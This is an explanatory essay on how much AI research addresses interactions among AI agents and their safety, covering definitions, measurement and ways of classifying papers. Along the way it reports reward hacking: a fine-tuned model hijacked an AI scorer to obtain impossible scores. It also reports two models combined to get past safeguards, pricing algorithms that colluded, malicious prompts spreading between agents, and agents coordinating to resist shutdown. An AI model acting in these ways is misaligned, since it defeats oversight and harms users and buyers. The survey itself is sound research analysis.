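# How much AI research effort goes to interactions among AI systems and their safety

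## The claim that interactions among AI systems are under-studied

Since about 2020, a number of AI researchers, and more recently some of their funders, have said that the field mostly studies AI systems one at a time and pays too little attention to how they interact. The claim is mainly about safety research, meaning work that aims to find or prevent harm. Checking it would require knowing what share of research deals with interacting AI systems. There is no agreed figure, and most of the people making the claim have not offered one.

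### Agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as calling software tools or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. A program that compares hotels, books a room and emails the receipt is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends a hotel is not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that it is not always clear which systems those are. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system.

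In a hypothetical case, a hotel chain and a hospital group each run a shopping agent that buys detergent for their laundries, and a wholesaler runs a pricing agent. Each agent follows sensible rules. The shopping agents hold six weeks' stock and buy early if the price is climbing. The pricing agent raises the price by 5% after each large order and lowers it when few orders come in. Each firm tests its own agent before using it. The shopping agents save money when tested against last year's prices, and the pricing agent keeps the warehouse from running empty when tested against last year's orders.

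Then the hotel's agent places a routine order, which raises the price 5%. The hospital's agent detects the rise and buys early, which raises the price again and gives the hotel's agent a reason to buy early too. Fourteen such orders nearly double the price (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98), and software can place fourteen orders in a minute. The hotel and the hospital end up with storerooms full of expensive detergent, and smaller customers can't afford any.

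All three agents did what their principals asked. The problem lies in how their rules interact, and the firms' tests could not have revealed it because they used last year's prices, which do not react to what a shopping agent does today. Separate ownership makes the problem harder, because nobody has access to all three agents or authority over them. A single company running all three could put them in one simulator and change any of their rules. Hammond and colleagues think developers may have to coordinate their safety tests for this reason, and that commercial secrecy could get in the way.

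Real examples exist, though they vary in quality. In a small driving experiment, Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and trained each further on one country's road conventions. One copy learned to pull right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to pull left, as in India. A separate vision model described road scenes, and each copy chose a move. Copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The mismatched pair failed in 31 of 40, although each copy was following its own convention. The experimenters chose the clashing conventions, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen on a road.

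One example from outside the laboratory is petrol pricing in Germany, where filling stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Investigations that Hammond and colleagues summarise found that margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Such an algorithm can learn that it is more profitable not to undercut a rival, even if no programmer intended this. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) attribute the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to the trading algorithms of competing firms. Neither kind of software resembles the general-purpose agents that companies sell now, so both cases are evidence about today's agents only by analogy.

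Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which single models asked to write code with security holes succeeded less than 3% of the time. A capable model with strict safeguards, working together with a weaker, jailbroken model, succeeded 43% of the time. A safety test of either model alone would have found little. One attacker directed both models, so the harm required more than one system but only one principal.

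### What the claimants wrote

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) traces research on interacting agents from computer simulations in the 1970s and 1980s through work on auctions, disaster response and automated negotiation, and says this research "exploded" in the two decades before the paper. Nobody claims that such research is missing altogether. The claim of neglect is narrower, and its wording has changed from one document to the next.

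Critch and Krueger wrote in June 2020 that much of the technical research people cite as relevant to catastrophic risks from AI "has been focussed primarily on single/single delegation", in which one human hands a task to one AI system. They sort research by the number of humans and AI systems involved, so "multi/multi" means several of each. To support their claim, they reviewed five research agendas from 2014 to 2018. On their reading, four do not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. The fifth, by Russell and colleagues, has a section on law and ethics that might qualify.

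That conclusion comes from reading five documents, not from a count. An agenda sets out what its authors hope to see done, which may differ from what researchers then do. The test also doesn't fully match the claim, because whether an agenda deals with several stakeholders depends on the number of people involved, not the number of AI systems. An agenda could fail the test and still cover one person who uses many AI systems.

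Critch and Krueger had a reason to care about the balance between research on single systems and research on many, as well as the amount of each. If researchers learn to make one powerful system serve one person well, companies will sell copies to many customers, and those copies will interact in a world they were not designed for. Progress on single systems can therefore bring harm sooner if research on many systems does not keep pace.

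In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues wrote that much AI research "has focused on improving the individual intelligence of agents and algorithms". On safety, they distinguished "vertical" problems, in which a machine must do what its principal wants, from "horizontal" ones, in which several principals want different things. They wrote that alignment research, which addresses the vertical problem, and research on human-machine interaction "relatively underprioritize problems of bargaining, credible communication, trust, and commitment".

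Among the claimants, only Dafoe and colleagues supported their claim with a count. Using keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", they sorted multi-agent papers by whether the players' interests coincide, partly clash or oppose each other completely. Papers on games of pure conflict received about 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent work, compared with 2% of those from economics papers and 4% of those from other multi-agent papers. Dafoe and colleagues inferred that machine learning had underexplored games with room for cooperation.

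The sorting was rough, as they said. The figure is also only one kind of multi-agent work's share of all multi-agent work, so it cannot show how large multi-agent work is within AI, which is the question here. Even within multi-agent work, the figure is a little awkward, since 10–15% for pure conflict leaves 85–90% for everything else.

The strongest wording comes from Hammond and colleagues, who in February 2025 called the risks of advanced multi-agent systems "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They added that "the vast majority of all AI safety research" had dealt with single AI systems. They said the risks had received little attention because multi-agent systems were still rare, or confined to controlled places like automated warehouses, and because the simpler problem of making one system safe remained unsolved.

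The "vast majority" claim comes with seven references, two of which, the agendas by Amodei and colleagues and by Leike and colleagues, were already on Critch and Krueger's list of five. Seven examples cannot establish a majority. The phrase is also imprecise, since it would fit a multi-agent share of 2% about as well as one of 20%.

Hammond and colleagues also note that several leading proposals for safe AI use more than one system. For example, one model might check another's work, or attack another during training to make it more robust. They describe such proposals as "implicitly multi-agent", but found very few studies of whether the models involved might collude. These proposals make it harder to measure how large the majority of research on single systems is, because counting them all as multi-agent research makes that majority smaller.

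The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report and which promotes and funds research on cooperation in AI, made an even broader claim. In the accompanying announcement, *New Report*, it described single agents and less advanced AI as "the focus of most research and policy discussions". This claim covers policy discussions as well as research, and it too comes without a figure.

Funders took up the claim in June 2026, in a joint call for proposals worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) states it most directly: "Most safety evaluations analyze models in isolation." In the same announcement, the company calls the sudden appearance of new behaviour in large groups of agents "a new area of research", though it acknowledges that foundational frameworks for multi-agent safety exist. It also writes that its effort over the previous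 ten years had gone into improving "individual AI models", including their safety. This is better evidence than a general remark about the field, because one large laboratory is describing its own priorities, but it too includes no figures.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, says that "more research is therefore urgently needed". The funders expect market forces to take care of some problems and others to "fall through the gaps". Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that handles the applications, repeats on its own page that the aim is to fill those gaps. The funders also acknowledge that most multi-agent systems in use today are teams of agents under one principal. Systems with many principals, the subject of the call, are only beginning to appear.

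These statements are less independent than their number suggests. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson co-wrote both the 2020 paper on cooperative AI and the 2025 report. The 2025 report cites both works from 2020, and the call lists the report as one of its three inspirations. Most of the people and organizations making the claim also work in the area or fund it, and would benefit if it grew. They may still be right, since people who work in a field may well see its gaps first. But repeating the claim adds little evidence for it, and a count of the research would help much more.

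### A share of what?

Those who make this claim variously compare multi-agent work with safety research, AI research in general, safety evaluations, or policy discussions. Each comparison implies a different share, meaning the effort on an area (the numerator) divided by the effort on a stated whole (the denominator). Suppose that 50 researchers worldwide work on the safety of interacting AI agents. This number and those below are invented, and are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

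| Stated whole (invented size) | Share made up by the same 50 researchers |
|---|---|
| 200 AI safety researchers | 25% |
| 5,000 researchers on multi-agent systems of any kind | 1% |
| 100,000 AI researchers | 0.05% |

The share of researchers working on interactions among AI systems depends on which group of researchers is used as the denominator. One writer could report a quarter and another one in two thousand, and both could be right. A share means little without its denominator, and two published shares are comparable only if their denominators match.

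Economists who study pricing algorithms may be doing research on interacting agents without appearing on any list of AI researchers. If an estimate of the share of researchers working on such interactions includes these economists in the numerator, it must also include them in the denominator, or the result is no longer a share.

The dates being compared matter as much. If the 50 researchers become 100 over three years while the 200 safety researchers become 800, effort on the area has doubled, but its share of safety research has halved from 25% to 12.5%. Whether a small or shrinking share amounts to neglect also depends on how much effort the area ought to receive.

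Headcounts can also overstate the share of effort when people work on a subject part time. The usual remedy is to count full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for the period in question. If each of the 50 spends one day of a five-day week on the subject, together they supply 10 FTE. Against 200 safety researchers who all work full time on safety, that is 5% of working time, compared with 25% by headcount.

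### Papers, money and people

Research effort can be measured in papers, money or people, and a field's share of the total can depend on which is counted. Suppose a company team and a university group have ten researchers each. The company team costs $10 million a year, much of it for computing, and publishes 5 papers. The university group costs $2 million and publishes 20. If the company team works on multi-agent safety and the university group on other safety problems, then multi-agent safety has 50% of the people, 83% of the money and 20% of the papers. Company teams often do spend more and publish less than university groups, since companies can afford more computing and have reasons to keep results to themselves.

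The three measures also differ in how soon they reflect new funding. The funders of the June 2026 call planned to notify applicants in autumn 2026 and to support projects for one to two years, so a count of papers from 2026 will include almost no work funded by the call. A count of grants would show the funding immediately. A count of people would show it when the new researchers start work, and would also include company researchers who never publish, provided that someone can find out what they work on.

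## What counts as research on interacting AI systems

Counting research on interacting AI systems requires a definition of it, and no agreed definition exists. Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* that a formal definition of a multi-agent system "remains elusive". They add that recent surveys mostly summarise software frameworks and benchmarks without explaining what "multi-agent" means.

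Three nested definitions cover most of what people mean by research on interacting AI systems. Multi-agent research is any research on interacting AI agents, whatever its purpose. Multi-agent safety research is the part meant to find, understand or reduce harm that arises from the interaction. Multi-principal safety research is the part of multi-agent safety research on agents that act for different principals. Two people classifying the same papers would still disagree about many of them without rules for applying the definitions.

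### Rules that two coders could apply

A work counts as multi-agent research if it studies at least two AI agents and one agent's actions can change what another does. The agents may be real, simulated or only described in mathematics.

Tian and colleagues give this kind of link an exact form. They draw each agent as a point, with an arrow from agent j to agent i if i observes what j produces. At each step, agent i draws its next state and output from a probability distribution:

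pᵢ(new state, output | previous state, input)

Agent i's input contains the latest outputs of all agents with an arrow to i, plus feedback from outside the system. Without arrows, the agents run side by side and don't interact, so a coder can start by looking for one arrow. An arrow in one direction is enough, since abstracts rarely make clear whether the second agent also influences the first.

The arrows miss some indirect influence. Two fishing agents that never exchange a message still affect each other if they take fish from the same lake, but this notation would treat the shrinking stock as outside feedback to each agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute researchers wrote for the Australian government, includes influence between agents through any channel, such as a shared file system. This wider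 test suits a count better, because agents with different owners may affect each other only indirectly.

Coders must also decide what counts as an agent and how many there are. Reid and colleagues treat each running copy of a model as an agent if it has its own context, so a program playing against a copy of itself counts as two agents. The parts of a larger program are harder to classify. Tian and colleagues describe a flight-booking system in which one component turns a customer's request into a query, another finds flights and another takes payment. All three are agents under their definition, which requires only a state, inputs, outputs and a way of updating. Reid and colleagues require a loop in which the system plans, acts and observes the result, so a component that only reformats a request would not qualify. A coder should leave such components out, because otherwise a lot of ordinary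 software would count as multi-agent research once its developers called its parts "agents".

Work counts as multi-agent safety research if a main aim is to find, explain, measure or reduce a harm, and if that harm would disappear or shrink considerably if the agents did not interact. The second condition follows Hammond and colleagues, who leave out any risk that could arise "in essentially the same way" with a single system. For example, a coding agent deleting a customer's files meets this condition if it did so because another agent passed on a false report, but not if it misread the customer's request.

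To count as multi-principal safety research, a paper must also study a situation in which the agents act for different people or organisations. One researcher usually runs every agent in an experiment, so the coder has to judge by the situation the experiment represents. For example, two language models that play a buyer and a seller have two principals, even if the same person runs both.

Whether agents have different goals is a poor guide to whether they have different principals. A company can set two of its own agents against each other as a test, and Hammond and colleagues point out that two strangers' self-driving cars share an overwhelming interest in not colliding. Assistants serving different employees of one company also have different principals, and Reid and colleagues note that they may meet in shared documents or calendars. Research on harm from their interaction therefore passes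 the rule, but their employer can still inspect or change all of them. A careful coder would record the employer's control too, because nobody had such authority over the three agents in the detergent example.

### Harm that comes from interaction

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as when the two driving models pulled to different sides of the road. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as rival sellers keeping prices high.

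Taken literally, these categories are so wide that most research on cooperation would count as safety research. Miscoordination is any shortfall from the best joint result among agents with a shared goal, so any paper that raises a robot football team's score has reduced it. Conflict covers every outcome where agents have partly clashing interests and one could have done better without another doing worse. To narrow the categories, a coder should look for harm to people, property or institutions, either in the study itself or in the real situation it represents, and not just a lower score in a game.

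The report by Hammond and colleagues also lists seven risk factors, which are conditions that make these failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to harm | An example the report discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents have private information, so they can deceive each other or fail to reach a bargain | Agents that learn to manipulate financial markets |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the behaviour of the whole group | False claims that spread through a network of AI systems |
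| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents that behave badly | Cooperation that fails to evolve among language-model agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other and set off feedback loops | The stock-market crash of May 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they carry out threats too rigidly | Automated military deterrence |
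| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | No case study |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new ways to attack and new things to attack | Models combined to get past safeguards |

The detergent price spiral would come under destabilising dynamics. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap and that there may be others. They call discussion of emergent agency "quite speculative" and knew of no case involving advanced agents. A coder may therefore find few papers on emergent agency, and a low count would be weak evidence that researchers had overlooked something.

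### Stress-testing and coordination research

Stress-testing a group of agents is easy to confuse with studying how agents coordinate. Researchers who stress-test a group put it in adverse or hostile conditions to find out how it fails. Those who study coordination look at how agents reach, keep or break joint arrangements, including unwanted ones.

Coordination research need not involve adversity or harm. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Köster and colleagues (2020) in which learning agents established conventions and switched between them, which is coordination research but probably not safety research. Sending a malicious message through a network of agents to see how far it spreads is a stress test, but it has little to do with coordination. Some studies are both coordination research and stress tests, such as the work of Barbi and colleagues (2025) on whether cooperation survives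 when some agents are malicious. "Coordination" and "stress test" are therefore best used as extra tags on a paper, and neither can replace the safety rule.

The distinction matters because researchers may have neglected one kind of work and not the other. In a February 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues say that coordination among agents with a common goal has been well studied for decades, but that to their knowledge developers applied security tests for the most advanced models "only to individual systems". A single total for both kinds of work could be large even if hardly anyone was running stress tests.

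The funders of the June 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, treat stress-testing as a subject of its own. They ask for stress tests of the infrastructure that agents use to identify themselves, communicate and build reputations. They argue that the communication protocols now spreading put usefulness ahead of security and will be hard to replace once established.

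### Nine hard cases

The verdicts below apply to the typical paper of each kind. The last column gives a change that would alter the verdict.

| Case | Multi-agent research | Multi-agent safety research | Multi-principal safety research | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's team of agents writes code | Yes | No | No | The paper studies how the agents pass errors to one another |
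| Two models debate before a human judge | Yes | No | No | The paper tests whether the debaters collude |
| One model monitors another | Yes | No | No | The monitored model attacks or colludes with the monitor |
| A game-playing program learns against copies of itself | Yes | No | No | The paper uses the game to study a harm outside it |
| Rival firms' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high | Yes | Yes | Yes | One firm owns all the algorithms |
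| Malicious instructions spread among one owner's agents | Yes | Yes | No | The instructions reach another owner's agents |
| Language models play a community that shares a resource | Yes | Yes | Yes | The models only stand in for people in a study of human behaviour |
| One AI system helps people cooperate | No | No | No | Each person sends an agent to negotiate |
| Game theory with no AI in it | No | No | No | The players represent AI agents |

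Reid and colleagues report that some commercial coding tools already start several worker agents and divide a task among them. A paper showing that such a team finishes more tasks than a single agent counts as multi-agent research but not as safety research. The paper by Tian and colleagues, whose experiments concern automating data science, is harder to classify. It passes the safety rule because safety is one of its two main aims, given equal weight with effectiveness. On safety, it examines how interaction can amplify or suppress a system's weaknesses.

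Debate is the hardest case to classify. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a person. They were worried that a capable system could mislead someone who can't check its answers, which could happen with only one system. Their paper is therefore both safety research and multi-agent research, but it is not multi-agent safety research as defined here.

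A coder who tagged papers "safety" and "multi-agent" separately and counted those with both tags would include papers on the safety methods that Hammond and colleagues call implicitly multi-agent. Including them could change the total considerably, because these methods have sizeable literatures. Anyone who publishes a count should give the figure with and without these papers.

Research on monitoring also doesn't count when the danger lies in one model. An example is *AI Control* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which is about staying safe when a model may be trying to subvert its overseers. An experiment by Hammond and colleagues does count. They trained a small language model further on 120 synthetic documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then told it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the prompt indicated that another language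 model would do the scoring, the model tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained scores of 1000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when the prompt indicated a human scorer.

The attack required another AI system as its target, so the experiment meets the safety rule. However, the trick came from the training documents, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary models would do the same.

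Game-playing programs count under the broad rule. When Silver and colleagues (2016) trained a Go program against versions of itself, each version shaped what the other learned, and leaving such work out would force coders to judge how strategic each game is. It is reasonable to object that the opponent was only a training tool, because in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Designers can therefore build a very strong player without thinking about other players at all, as Hammond and colleagues explain. Including such work means that the broad total contains a lot of research with little bearing on, say, shopping agents.

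Research on pricing algorithms meets all three rules. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, concerns harm to buyers from software that competing firms use. Hammond and colleagues doubt that such simple software can intend to collude, but the rule does not require intent. A coder searching for the word "safety" might miss the paper, which appeared in an economics journal.

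Research on malicious instructions is single-agent if the attack stops at the first agent and multi-agent if that agent passes it to a second. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studies malicious text that passes from one language model to another. The funders of the 2026 call cite it as an example of the work they want in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, the part of the call about groups of agents, but they exclude defences that protect an individual agent from malicious text on a web page. The attacker is not a principal of any agent, so the attack alone does not make the case multi-principal.

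*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) is a good test case for simulated societies. According to Hammond and colleagues, the researchers gave 15 language models three shared resources to manage: a lake with fish, a common pasture and an environment that industry pollutes. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. The agents cause the collapse by jointly overusing the resource, so this is safety research. They play separate users of the resource, which implies separate principals, but none of them acts for a real person, so the last "yes" in the paper's row is the least certain in the table.

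To classify a paper on human-AI cooperation, coders mainly have to count the AI systems in it. Hammond and colleagues cite Bakker and colleagues (2022) for the idea of AI as a mediator between people. A single mediator counts as one agent, however many people it serves. This boundary may shift over time. Reid and colleagues warn that companies build customer-facing agents assuming they will deal with a human, while customers are beginning to send their own agents. Coders can only classify a paper by what the researchers studied.

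Theoretical work counts when the players in it represent AI agents. One example is *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), which the Cooperative AI Foundation cites in connection with the danger that agents coordinate to resist modification or shutdown. Nash's 1950 work on bargaining doesn't involve AI, so it falls outside every count, even though a lot of later research on interacting agents uses it.

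### Purpose, method or likely use

These rules classify work as multi-agent research based on what the researchers studied, and as safety research based on why they studied it. A single criterion, such as method or likely use, could be used for both, but each has drawbacks.

People classifying papers would probably agree most often if they looked only at method, because they can see in a paper whether two agents interact. But method alone cannot separate a paper on moving warehouse robots faster from one on stopping them from hitting people, because both may use identical simulations.

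Purpose separates them, but coders have to rely on what authors say about their own work, and authors have reasons to say that it concerns safety, such as getting a safety grant. Schmidt Sciences and its fellow funders guard against this by rejecting proposals whose main contribution is better performance at a task and whose safety analysis is "secondary or post hoc". Coders can apply a similar check by ignoring the paragraphs about safety and seeing whether the main result still makes a complete paper. If it does, safety was probably not a main aim.

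Likely use is a poor basis for a count because coders would have to predict each result's effects, and the same result can help or hurt safety. Reid and colleagues point out that agents may coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't read. A method for shortening messages might therefore prevent miscoordination and also make collusion harder to detect, so two coders could predict opposite effects with equal justification. A count by purpose, however, measures only the effort aimed at safety. It misses research done for other reasons that turns out to help safety, which a count by likely use would include.

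### One label or several

Many papers have more than one topic. A study of whether a monitoring model colludes with the model it watches is about both oversight and interaction. A coder can assign each paper one topic (single-label coding) or every topic that fits (multi-label coding). Hammond and colleagues use multi-label coding for their thirteen case studies, often marking a case with several of the three failure types and seven risk factors.

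The choice can change the result substantially. Suppose that, of 100 safety papers, four deal only with multi-agent safety, six deal equally with multi-agent safety and one other topic, and 90 each deal with a single other topic.

| Way of counting | Share for multi-agent safety |
|---|---|
| One label per paper, with the six assigned to their other topic | 4% |
| One label per paper, with the six assigned to multi-agent safety | 10% |
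| Several labels, as a share of papers | 10% |
| Several labels, as a share of labels (10 out of 106) | 9.4% |
| Each paper divided equally among its labels | 7% |

All five figures describe the same papers. If each paper gets one label, the topics' shares add up to 100%, but the share for multi-agent safety depends on how coders classify papers that fit several topics. Filing papers by technique will tend to lower that share, because a paper on collusion between monitors, for example, would count as monitoring research. If papers can have several labels, each counts toward every topic it fits, but the shares add up to 106%, so they aren't parts of a whole.

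To measure how much research deals with interacting agents, coders do best to apply the three rules as separate yes-or-no questions and ignore a paper's other topics. They can then mark whether multi-agent safety is the paper's main topic, which gives a lower figure to report alongside the higher one. Ambiguity about whether it must be the main topic also affects comparisons between existing counts, such as a study of 80 papers from AI companies and a 2025 review of safety agendas with a group called "multi-agent first".

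### Where a funding call and a government framework draw the line

The June 2026 funding call and the Australian framework of August 2026 are both about agents that cross organisational boundaries. Neither provides a ready-made definition of multi-principal safety research, because each differs from that field in a different way.

The call is narrower in most respects. Schmidt Sciences and its partners want technical work with the most advanced models in realistic conditions. They exclude purely philosophical or policy research, technical work on unequal access to agents, and "toy systems", such as simple auctions that nobody has a credible plan to extend to realistic agents. These terms would probably rule out a study of ordinary pricing algorithms and a legal study of who pays when two firms' agents cause a loss, although both pass the multi-principal rule. The funders say that some of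 the excluded work is being pursued through other channels and that some does not fit the call's technical focus. They do not claim that all of it lies outside multi-agent safety.

The call is wider than multi-principal safety research in one respect. The funders exclude solutions that rely on one party controlling every agent, but they allow some studies of failures that involve only one party. Their examples of dangerous group abilities include work by Jones and colleagues in which a single attacker combined two models.

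Reid and colleagues divide systems by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In the next, several organisations accept common rules, as they might on a marketplace. In the last, agents meet in open environments with no central authority. The framework fully covers single-owner systems, for which the funders will not pay for solutions. It also covers organisational questions, such as who authorised an agent and who answers for its actions. Work on these questions would count as research on multi-agent safety but would probably not meet the call's technical requirement.

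The framework is stricter about which agents qualify. Reid and colleagues consider only agents that use large language models, which again excludes the simpler pricing algorithms. They also assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents. They therefore leave some multi-principal cases to future work, such as two people sending their personal agents to haggle over a second-hand car, even though the call's exclusions don't rule this out.

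Using grants from the call to measure multi-principal safety research will therefore miss most of the relevant work by economists and lawyers. The Australian framework's reference list would be no more reliable as a sample, because it also includes sources chosen to help organisations govern agents that have only one owner.

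## How papers are found and sorted

Coders can apply the three rules by hand to a few hundred papers, but not to a whole field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) analysed 69,290 papers from only ten conferences over six years. One person reading one abstract a minute, 40 hours a week, would need about 29 weeks to read all the abstracts.

Researchers who count papers therefore use faster methods for most of the sorting. They can use the subject categories that authors choose, search for keywords, group papers that cite one another, or have a language model read the abstracts. Each method misses some relevant papers and includes some irrelevant ones. A method's sensitivity is the fraction of relevant papers that it finds, its specificity is the fraction of irrelevant papers that it leaves out, and its precision is the fraction of the papers it picks that are relevant.

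### Subject categories

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Authors choose a main category for each paper and can add others. One category, cs.MA, is for multi-agent systems, so a researcher can count the papers in it and divide by the number in all the categories that make up AI. Anyone can repeat the count in a few minutes. The monthly lists for cs.MA show 60 entries in *Authors and titles for January 2021* (2021) and 138 in *Authors and titles for May 2023* (2023), although a rise like this may come from more research, more posting or a change in where authors file their papers.

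The category misses papers filed elsewhere. The reference list of *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) gives cs.AI, the general AI category, for AutoGen and CAMEL, two well-known 2023 papers on groups of language-model agents. Such lists usually give only the main category, so a count that includes additional categories might recover some papers of this kind. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) searched for multi-agent papers in cs.SE, the software-engineering category. Economists who study pricing algorithms may not post on arXiv at all.

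The category also includes papers that don't meet the broad rule. One entry from March 2024 simulates a measles outbreak in New Zealand, and its agents represent people, not AI systems. The cs.MA label doesn't indicate a paper's purpose, so counting the papers that carry it can at best approximate the total for all multi-agent research and can't identify which of them are about safety.

### Keyword searches

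A keyword search returns every paper whose title or abstract contains certain words. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for papers with a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "train". Their search of two large databases in November 2023 returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 by snowballing, or following citations outwards from a few influential papers. After reading the results, they kept 383, about one in seven.

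The other six in seven show how much an unchecked search can let in. Common words have too many meanings. Silva points out that "alignment" can refer to lining up images, and "agent" is at least as ambiguous. Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, found that researchers on epidemics and cancer write about "agent-based models", while ecologists mostly call them "individual-based models". A search for "agent-based" would bring in cancer simulations that have nothing to do with AI agents, and someone looking for such simulations would miss most of the ecology papers.

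The terms for these systems also change over time. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), "agentic AI" came into wide use only in late 2023, so a search for that phrase undercounts earlier research on the same systems. Some of the apparent growth in research would therefore come from the change in vocabulary. Adding older phrases to the search, such as "autonomous agent", reduces the problem.

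Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested their keywords before relying on them. They compiled 114 safety terms from surveys of the field and tried them on 225 papers with known labels. The terms matched 90.67% of the safety papers, but they also matched 41.3% of the non-safety papers.

Neither figure is likely to hold for the whole field. The safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords, which probably inflated the measured sensitivity. The measured specificity is too low for at least one large part of the collection, since only 13% of 15,407 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, matched any of the safety or ethics terms. A third of the test papers were about ethics, which shares a lot of vocabulary with safety, so they may have raised the false-positive rate. Anyone counting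 multi-agent research would do better to measure specificity on a random sample of the papers to be sorted.

Roytburg and Miller's printed list of safety terms includes "emergent behavior" and "multipolar dynamics" but not "multi-agent" or "collusion". A paper on colluding agents would pass the filter only if its abstract contained one of the listed terms.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) adjusted each search until about 90% of the results were relevant. This figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many relevant papers the search missed. They also dropped some topics, such as verifiability, because every search returned too many irrelevant papers. The same could easily happen with multi-agent safety, since its papers use words such as "cooperation" and "game" that are common across the sciences.

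Coding errors can also wrongly exclude relevant papers from a search. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) had to correct *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* for this reason.

### Clusters of papers that cite one another

Researchers can group papers by who cites whom, without choosing search terms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for a collection with roughly 90% of the world's scientific literature. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* explains that an algorithm treats each citation as a link and sorts papers into clusters, so that the papers in one cluster cite each other more than they cite papers in any other. A researcher can then look at what a cluster's papers have in common, label the cluster and count its papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*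 describes a later version of the method, which also uses similar wording in titles and abstracts.

Clusters can bring together papers that use different names for the same thing if their authors cite each other, but often they don't. Pugh and her colleagues concluded that biologists in different subfields exchange little knowledge about agent-based models, even though they use much the same mathematics. Research on multi-agent safety is spread across machine learning, computer security and economics. A paper on colluding pricing agents that cites twenty economists and five AI researchers will probably be grouped with economics papers. New papers are also hard to place because few others have cited them yet.

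Counting a whole cluster includes any unrelated papers in it, and the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that some clusters have no single clear topic. If a small research area has no cluster of its own, the researcher must count either a much larger cluster or nothing. Comparisons over time are also difficult because a paper's cluster can change whenever the algorithm runs again, according to the Observatory's *Documentation* for its combined set of research and patent clusters.

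### Language models that read abstracts

To sort papers with a language model, researchers write a definition and rules for borderline cases, attach a paper's title and abstract, and ask the model for a label. The model can use context, so it can usually separate papers about aligning images from papers about aligning AI systems.

Silva did this in two stages. A cheap model first assigned each paper to ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, with instructions to choose ethics or safety when in doubt. That left 8,374 papers. A second model, using a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of hard cases, confirmed 6,408 of them. Using the long prompt only on papers that passed the first stage cut the cost by about 81%.

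Another approach is to train a classifier on articles that people have labelled as AI safety research or not. CSET's staff labelled the articles for its classifier and revised their definition as they went, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools*. In a public dataset, CSET supplies the safety label only for English-language works that other classifiers have already assigned to AI, computer vision, robotics or language processing. The study of German petrol prices might therefore never reach the safety classifier.

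A model that reads only abstracts misses anything that appears only in the body of a paper, and it can't assess papers that have no abstract. Silva dropped only 54 papers for this reason, but in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, 602 of 1,484 records had no abstract. Silva's first stage also wrongly included some game theory papers that used fairness only as a motivating example. A count of safety research could similarly include papers on games between AI agents that mention safety only as motivation.

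The definition in the prompt can affect the results more than the model's mistakes do. Silva compared results with Roytburg and Miller, who had also used a language model. Of the 1,882 papers they had labelled safety research, Silva's first stage labelled 27.3% as safety research, 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. Most of the difference comes from Silva's narrower definition, which excludes a lot of work on making ordinary models robust. A share of "safety research" would therefore have a different denominator under each definition.

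### How well models agree with people

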